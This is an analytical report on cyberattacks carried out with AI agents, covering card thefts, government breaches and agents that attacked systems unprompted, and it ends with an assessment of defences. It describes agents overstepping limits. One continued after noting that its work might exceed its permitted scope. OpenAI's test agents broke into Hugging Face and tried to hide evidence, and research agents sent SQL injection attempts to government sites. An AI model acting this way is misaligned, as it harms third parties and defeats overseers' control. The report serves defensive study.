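BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes a hacker who accessed data from at least 14 companies and tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency. It gives "recon this" as an example of his instructions to a Claude agent. He had also asked that agent to edit his CV, which contained his full name.

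This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to understand the later steps of an intrusion. The novice probably couldn't recognise and correct a false result, as the professionals in the espionage campaign could, but Claude still got him to the data at company after company. He seems to have had trouble making money from his access, though. OALABS reports that his attempts included researching access brokers, who sell footholds to other criminals.

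### Card theft from shops and payment companies

Gambit's report of 22 September 2026 describes an attacker who used three open-source AI agents. Strix looked for flaws in the targets' websites, and Cairn exploited them. Hermes directed the operation and took part in some attacks. One operator steered the agents with short commands, according to *ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт* (Antipov, 2026).

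The campaign began in July, but the most detailed figures cover only 10 to 15 September. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) reports that the attacker targeted up to 100 companies in that period and broke into at least 27. Gambit found code that copied customers' card details at checkout on 19 websites.

More than 600,000 card records came from two of the victims, so most of the break-ins produced nothing comparable. Planting card-stealing code on a shop's payment page requires little or no lateral movement, because customers type their details into a page the attacker already controls. The total number of stolen cards is therefore a poor measure of how well the agents moved through networks.

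The attacks were cheap. Gambit estimated the cost of using the AI agents at between $3.13 and $79.31 per company, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, puts the typical cost at about $25. If 27 of 100 targets fell, each successful break-in cost a little over $90, not counting servers and other expenses. (Reports disagree about which models the attacker used. Both of these name Claude and DeepSeek, but InternetUA adds Kimi and Constantin adds GLM.)

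At these prices, the attacker could afford to give up on about 70 companies, like the less choosy criminal in the Larkfield example. This approach works well for stealing cards from whichever shops are vulnerable, but it gives little evidence about whether the same agents could get into a particular shop.

BriefTea's *AI agents steal 600,000 credit cards from 27 companies* mentions that the agents also destroyed data automatically, which could alert a victim to an intrusion it might otherwise have missed.

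SOCRadar's report of 30 November describes a similar operation, in which an operator used Strix against 26 payment and affiliate providers between 17 and 25 November. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent made more than 40,000 tool calls in 28 runs and logged 105 flaws. The operator's single prompt asked for an "authorized security assessment". The agent briefly flagged that the work might exceed its permitted scope, then continued.

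The runs used 7.44 billion tokens in total and cost roughly $3 each. Each run used about 266 million tokens, more than twice the largest budget AISI allowed on The Last Ones, though the two figures may count tokens differently. A shortage of tokens is therefore unlikely to stop a criminal who uses cheap models.

The attacker took 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors, including 400,250 for unexpired cards. The logs record Strix's search for flaws in detail. The extraction of the card data matters most for judging what agents do after entry, but SOCRadar has only medium confidence that agents running in Cairn carried it out.

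At a fourth processor, the attacker gained access to the operating system, but SOCRadar found no card data from that company. The data may have been on another system that the attacker couldn't reach, or the agent may not have searched well enough. Reports rarely mention footholds like this one, which led to nothing of value.

SOCRadar hasn't linked the operation to a known group. The attacker used two of the tools from Gambit's case, but anyone can download them, so they don't show that the same person was responsible for both.

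### The breach reported in Spain

On 14 September 2026 Francisco Pérez Bes, president of Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), announced what the agency called the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent. The agent scanned what he described as "generic files" and was then able to log in. Once inside, it searched the application for flaws and used those it found to change personal data and open invoices.

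The agent had to find new flaws after getting in, which agents can't do according to the simple argument about stalling. But there is very little public evidence. Pérez Bes was describing a breach notification that his agency had yet to investigate, and he didn't name the organisation or the model. In its announcement, the AEPD called the agent an instrument for linking the phases of the attack. Muncaster infers from this that a person was deliberately using the agent, but nobody has said what that person decided.

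### How closely people directed the agents

Some attackers gave their agents much more guidance than the person who targeted the payment companies did. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into nine Mexican government organisations. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* gives Gambit's count of 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands. That is about five commands per prompt, which suggests that the attacker checked the work fairly often.

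AI also helped this attacker choose what to take. A custom tool sent information from 305 internal servers to an OpenAI model and produced almost 2,600 reports on them. A team of people would normally need a long time to read through hundreds of unfamiliar servers, so the reports may have been as useful to the attacker as AI's help with breaking in. Live Science reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records.

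Professional criminals use agents for similar work. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code during intrusions into six organisations in late June 2026. Gambit investigated a separate case in which Russian-speaking attackers used Cursor, an AI coding tool, against seven companies. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* concludes from Gambit's investigation that the near-term danger is experienced criminals using agents to skip slow manual steps, rather than agents replacing the criminals.

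That description fits the Cursor case fairly well, but not the novice, who had little experience for an agent to build on. The payment company attacks also needed much less supervision than the Mexican ones. The attacker's workload apparently depends on the tools and the target, and the published cases differ too much to show a clear trend.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They then reached internal datasets and credentials for some of Hugging Face's services, according to SOCRadar, which summarises both companies' accounts. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July and found no tampering with its public models. GitGuardian says reusable credentials gave the agents access to live systems, and notes that Hugging Face's own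 monitoring detected the activity within days. The attack involved 1,200 agents, according to BetaKit's summary of reports by OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator. The agents sent tens of thousands of messages before the break-in and tried to hide the evidence afterwards. METR had only two days with OpenAI's full data and relied on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable" to analyse it, so its account of how the attacking agents behaved is less certain than the record of what they reached.

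*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases through basic means such as exposed credentials.

Agents have also tried SQL injection during what looks like ordinary research. Transluce, a research lab, found that in May and June 2026, agents looking for school and divorce statistics sent hacking attempts to a US Education Department website and to Library and Archives Canada (Bot Mutiny, *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say*, 2026). On 17 June the agents made more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department site, including a basic SQL injection attempt. The data they were looking for seemed to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well AI systems find information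 online.

Transluce found no sign that any of the attempts succeeded, and the Education Department found no effect on its services. Canada's security agency also saw no indication of a breach, according to *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (Nichols, 2026). Transluce doesn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but says the tactics are consistent with activity it had previously linked to the company. Because the agents appear to have gained no foothold, these attempts don't show what they would have done after entry.

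### A marked rise since September

Two reports from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI has led to more attacks. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

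Both statements can be right, because they cover different periods. The September sentence is the reporter's own observation, from an article about another of the centre's warnings. The November statement comes from the centre and draws on incidents that organisations in several sectors reported, but the coverage gives no figures. Some of the increase could come from defenders getting better at recognising agents.

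Anthropic's September threat report (2026) described a state spy, a political activist and several profit-seeking criminals who had each already used AI agents to attack many victims in ways that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. The rise in such attacks since then may have more to do with how easily other attackers can get the tools. The National Cyber Security Centre blames ready-made hacking software that anyone can combine with cheap AI models. It names Artex as the most prominent program and lists several others, including Cairn. Artex was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

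The centre found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get. It says the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from failures. An agent can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

These observations fit the better-documented intrusions, in which agents mostly used known flaws and badly stored credentials. The novice could have downloaded the same hacking programs without Claude, but it is hard to believe that he could have used them well enough to get into 14 companies.

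The centre also says that the agents' activity is noisy and easy to detect, although future tools may be quieter. Over a long attack chain, an agent that tries everything gives defenders many chances to notice it, but AISI's strongest results came from a network where nobody responded to alerts.

### Intrusions that nobody reports

Investigators learned about many of these cases because the attackers were careless. The people behind the shop and payment company thefts left their own servers open to the internet. Gambit discovered the Mexican intrusions because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Cisco Talos, the network company's research arm, based a study on prompt logs that attackers left behind by mistake.

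A more careful attacker would leave less evidence. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because the attackers used Claude through its service, but no company can monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Without the logs, investigators may also mistake an agent's work for that of a fast human or an ordinary script. Published cases therefore probably include too few skilled attackers and may understate what agents can do when experts use them.

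Published cases probably also make agents look more reliable than they are. Suppose agents gain 1,000 footholds and steal data in 50 cases. If investigators publish 20 of those 50 cases and none of the other 950, every public case is a success, even though the agents failed to steal data 95% of the time. Companies have little reason to announce an intrusion in which nothing was taken, and security firms have a commercial reason to publicise the most dramatic cases.

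A few reports do include the number of targets an attacker tried. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins among about 30 targets, Gambit found at least 27 among up to 100, and SOCRadar found card theft at 3 of 26. But these figures don't separate failures to get in from failures after entry. To measure how often agents fail to chain a foothold to further steps, investigators would need to count the footholds and how many of them led further. The logs that attackers leave behind could sometimes provide these counts, since they record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

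Breach notifications could fill part of the gap, because organisations have to report certain breaches to agencies like the AEPD even if the attacker made no mistakes. But an organisation can report only the breaches it notices, and it also has to recognise that an agent was responsible. The federal agency in CISA's exercise missed a human team for five months, so it would have been unlikely to recognise an agent.

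## Which defences stop a break-in from spreading?

A break-in stops spreading when the attacker lacks something needed for the next step, such as a working password, permission to write a file or a route to another machine. Defenders can take many of these away in advance, even if they don't know which flaw an attacker will use to get in.

The table groups the main defences by the attack precondition each removes. The last column is based on how the attack steps work, not on measurements of real attacks.

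| Defence | Precondition it removes | Which flaws it affects | What it leaves open | Stops or slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating data from instructions | The server interprets a visitor's input as part of a query, file path or template | All three, with a different fix for each | Places the developers missed; products that let users write templates | Stops the flaw wherever developers apply it |
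| Low-privilege accounts | The application's accounts have rights it doesn't need | SQL injection: closes the file and command routes. Path traversal: fewer readable files. Template injection: code still runs, but with fewer rights | Everything the application itself may read or change | Stops steps that need the missing rights |
| Keeping secrets out of readable files | A file contains a usable password or key | Mainly path traversal | Code running as the application can usually still get the secret | Stops theft by file reading; slows an attacker who can run code |
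| Replacing secrets after a breach | A stolen password or key still works | All three | Any second way in that the attacker has set up | Stops use of the old copies |
| Restricting outbound connections | A compromised machine can contact the attacker's machines | Mainly template injection, and SQL injection that has led to code execution | Data and commands inside ordinary web requests and replies | Usually slows |
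| Network segmentation | A compromised machine can reach the next one | All three, once the attacker tries to move on | Routes the application needs; machines that manage both sides | Stops if no route remains, otherwise slows |

### Fixing the flaw itself

In March 2024, after the MOVEit attacks, the US government urged software makers to eliminate SQL injection from their products. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) recommends parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's values to the database separately. MySQL has supported these since 2004. The alert describes the main alternative, cleaning the input, as brittle and hard to enforce at scale. CVE-2025-1094 supported this view a year later, because the flaw was in PostgreSQL's own functions for cleaning text.

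Parameterised queries protect only values. Table and field names are part of the command, so a program that takes them from a visitor's request needs to check them against a fixed list of permitted names. McKinsey's Lilli handled values safely but not field names, which left it open to injection.

In May 2024, CISA and the FBI published a similar alert on path traversal, also called directory traversal, titled *Eliminating Directory Traversal Vulnerabilities in Software*. According to the alert, the industry has documented effective remedies for more than two decades. CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting included 55 of these flaws (CISA, 2024).

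Both alerts are aimed at manufacturers, because a company that buys a packaged product can't rewrite the product's queries. The SQL injection alert asks manufacturers' senior executives to order formal code reviews, and encourages customers to ask suppliers whether they have done them.

Template injection is just as easy to prevent where developers write all the templates. A product that lets its users write them has to depend on restricted engines and sandboxes, which have a poor record.

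### Limiting what a foothold can use

Developers will miss some flaws, so the other defences in the table assume that an attacker has got in.

Low-privilege accounts work especially well against SQL injection, because an ordinary database login has no direct way to write a file or start a program. They do less against template injection, because the attacker's code still runs and a restricted account only limits what it can access.

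An application can fetch its database password from a separate service when it starts, instead of keeping it in a file. An attacker who can only read files then has much less to steal, although old copies may survive in backups and logs. An attacker who can run code as the application can often still request the password from the same service. Short-lived credentials help in that case because a stolen copy soon expires.

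Restricting outbound connections makes it harder for an attacker to control a compromised machine or send data from it. At the water utility in CISA's exercise, a gateway with no outbound internet access kept the red team from setting up its usual remote control. But a web server has to respond to visitors, and an attacker can hide stolen data in those responses. The MOVEit web shell received its instructions in incoming web requests, so blocking outbound connections would not have disabled it. Path traversal doesn't need an outbound connection either, because the server returns the file in its response.

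Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only the traffic that each part needs. For example, a web server might be able to reach only one database. An attacker who controls the server can still misuse that route, and an administrator's machine that connects to every part can undo the separation.

### Stopping a step and slowing it down

Some defences make a step impossible while they remain in place. If a database login has no right to write files, every attempt to write one through it will fail, however often the attacker tries. Other defences only lower the attacker's odds of success or add work, such as giving an administration page an obscure address, blocking the attacker's internet address, or turning off the standard way to run a command while leaving others available.

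The difference between slowing an attack and stopping it is sometimes a matter of degree. A long random password only slows guessing, but by so much that cracking it is practically impossible.

Slowing an attacker down was worth more when a person had to make each attempt, because a person's time is expensive. Suppose a defence cuts the chance of completing a step from 50% to 5% per attempt, so the attacker needs 20 attempts on average instead of 2. A person who spends a day on each attempt faces about a month of work and may well choose another victim. If an agent's attempts cost $3 each, roughly the price of a run in the attacks on payment companies, the average cost of completing the step rises from $6 to $60.

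Retries become risky for the attacker again if failures have consequences. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that defenders permanently shut the attacker out after a failed attempt. If attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

| Chance of success per attempt | Nobody responds | Defenders catch 10% of failures | Defenders catch 50% of failures |
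|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% |
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% |

If nobody responds, the slowing defence only delays an attacker who can keep trying. If defenders catch even a tenth of the failed attempts, the defence cuts the attacker's chance of success from 91% to 34%. Slowing an attacker is therefore much more useful to an organisation that acts on its alarms.

Locking an account after five wrong passwords has a similar effect, because it limits attempts even if nobody notices them. It also lets an attacker lock out genuine users.

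### Decoys and alarms

A decoy is a machine, account or file that has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports research by the security firms Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity in which decoys often fooled AI models. The research also found that AI attacks were more effective at breaking in than at later stages, which matches the older test results better than the newest ones.

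Decoys work well against agents that search exhaustively, since an agent that tries every password it finds will also try the planted one. However, *Rouxii* (2026) found that how well decoys worked changed sharply once an attacking agent knew their typical signs. If defenders install a popular decoy program with its standard settings, attackers may therefore be able to teach their agents to recognise it.

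Someone also has to act on an alert. In CISA's exercises, the federal agency and Organisation A both had genuine alerts about the red team, but neither stopped it.

### An AI defender on the same network

Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, says its automated AI defender cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55% in an April study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). All nine authors work for companies that sell products in this area. Six, one of whom is also at the University of Naples, work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the two defending models in the study. The other three work for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks.

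The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics designed to run on a customer's own hardware. On two simpler networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, which are hidden strings of text. The researchers tried putting a defender on one machine, putting one on every machine, and having a single central defender control them all. On two more complex networks, they counted the machines the attacker took over.

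| Network and defence | Attacker's result with no defender | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, defender on one | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 machines, defender on each or in the centre | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, defender on one | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| 30 machines, defender on each or in the centre | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
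| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

The claim of 0% to 55% leaves out the less successful defences. The upper figure seems to come from the company network, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. But with a defender on a single machine, the attacker still collected 60% to 70% of the flags, and in one case more than it had with no defender. On the company network, alias2-mini didn't reduce the number of machines lost.

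Some of the zeros also came from defences that no business would accept. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The study scored flags and captured machines, not whether the websites still worked, so a defence that cut off all the customers still counted as a complete success.

The attacker adapted when a defence covered only part of the network. On the six-machine network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes. The attacker then moved to a second web server with the same flaw, took login keys from it and used them to reach four databases, which still had default passwords.

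Segmentation kept the attacker out of part of the 30-machine network, even without a defender. Ten databases were in a separate part of the network, behind one management machine. The attacker never found the way through, so it missed all ten flags there, but a more capable agent might have found it.

#### Where passwords decided the outcome

When there was no defender, the attacker took over the company network using default passwords, reused passwords and the network's own administration tools. It exploited no software flaws.

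When Claude Opus 4.6 defended that network, it changed every password in the Windows domain and blocked the attacker's address, but it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The password changes worked as intended until the attacker logged in to that system and found a record of the defender's commands, which included an administrator's new password. The attacker still gained control of the domain, though it took about 12 hours instead of 4.

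The defence of the two linked organisations went much better. The attacker's scans set off 4,157 alerts, and Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for another six hours to get round the block. It disguised its address and wrote its own programs to guess passwords through a remote-access console that the defender had left unprotected. It reached the login prompts but had no valid password.

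The attacker also failed to get into either organisation when Alias2-mini was defending, mainly because the accounts already had strong passwords and the servers already limited repeated login attempts. Alias2-mini put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the organisations' firewalls, and watched the wrong part of the network.

The defenders had large advantages in these tests. On the two more complex networks, they started 30 minutes early, with a map and administrator passwords for every machine. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that this probably makes detection look more effective than it would be against a quieter attacker. They also appear to report only one run for each arrangement. Claude Opus 4.6 is much weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy, though a newer model could be used for defence as well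 as attack.

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, the company's promotion of the study, mentions the forgotten monitoring passwords. It also claims total prevention in "multiple military-grade configurations". The study found total prevention in only one military scenario. This happened with both defending models, but in one of those runs the defender contributed little to the result.

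### What the National Cyber Security Centre advises

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has responded to AI attackers mostly by asking organisations to do familiar things faster. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, covers the tools behind the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin, it says best practice could prevent nearly everything the centre has seen.

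A week later, the result on Zero Energy prompted a second post, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The trade site summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* lists its priorities:

- remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it, and patch the rest within hours;
- replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that staff can't scan, patch or monitor, and meanwhile assume that attackers may already be inside them;
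- use passkeys where possible and a second login step elsewhere, keep tested backups, and practise responding to an incident.

A passkey is a login key that stays on a person's device or in their password manager, so the website has no password for an attacker to steal. Many of the intrusions in CISA's exercises relied on a stolen password being enough to log in, which passkeys prevent. Passkeys don't stop an attacker who has stolen a session token or signing key, and they rarely suit the service accounts that programs use, because no person is present to approve the login.

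Patching within hours helps only once a patch exists. CL0P attacked MOVEit before Progress knew about the flaw, and Check Point's customers were exposed for seven weeks before the fix. Taking a system off the internet protects it against unknown flaws too, which is a good reason to do it first.

The NCSC also suggests moving many systems behind a corporate VPN or an identity service. This leaves fewer systems that a stranger can reach, but it makes the VPN's own security more important, and the Pulse Secure and Check Point attacks both began with a flaw in the VPN appliance. An organisation that follows this advice needs to patch the VPN faster than anything else and limit what anyone logged in through it can reach.

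According to the post, the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. But the post says it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's baseline security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable.

It also expects comparable abilities to reach open-weight models during 2027. Organisations that last analysed their risks in 2025 or earlier probably need to do so again.

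### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, argues that AI hasn't changed which defences work, only how quickly organisations need to apply them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He blames the growing risk on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, not on new kinds of attack. The recorded intrusions by AI agents mostly support his view.

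David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, is more pessimistic about what AI can do for defenders. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), he argues that attackers can use AI far more freely, for two reasons. An attacker's agent can easily tell whether an exploit worked, but a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad defensive action can break the system it was supposed to protect. For example, a patch might take down the VPN, or a firewall rule might stop part of the business from working. Somebody therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

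These views are compatible, and Chismon co-wrote the November post that recommends best practice. He thinks the established defences still work, but that organisations can't count on AI to apply them. The sharper disagreement is with Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who expect AI defenders to improve as much as AI attackers, because both sides can use the same models.

Their own experiments give Chismon some support. Some defenders cut off every server, and alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine four hours into the company test and could do nothing more. A human administrator who did either at work would have caused a serious incident.

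Chismon's argument is weaker for defensive work done away from live systems. An agent that looks for SQL injection in a company's own code can test each suspected flaw on a copy and get as clear a signal as an attacker would. It can also read the source code, which an outsider often can't. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, proposes using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection. The NCSC is planning a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

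Chismon accepts that some uses are safe to start with, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. He suggests judging each proposed use by how far its effects reach, how severe they could be, how critical the system is, how predictable the action is and whether someone can reverse it. By that test, an agent might be allowed to isolate one employee's laptop without human approval, but not to disconnect a hospital's patient records.

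The two positions conflict over speed. Horne says major suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month. AI helps suppliers find and fix them, but each customer still has to install the updates, and the NCSC wants the urgent ones in place within hours. A company that tests every patch thoroughly will miss that deadline, but letting an agent install patches untested risks the kind of outage Chismon describes.

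Removing an attack's preconditions in advance avoids some of this pressure. An administrator can revoke an unused database privilege or close an unused network route at a quiet time, and restore it if something breaks.
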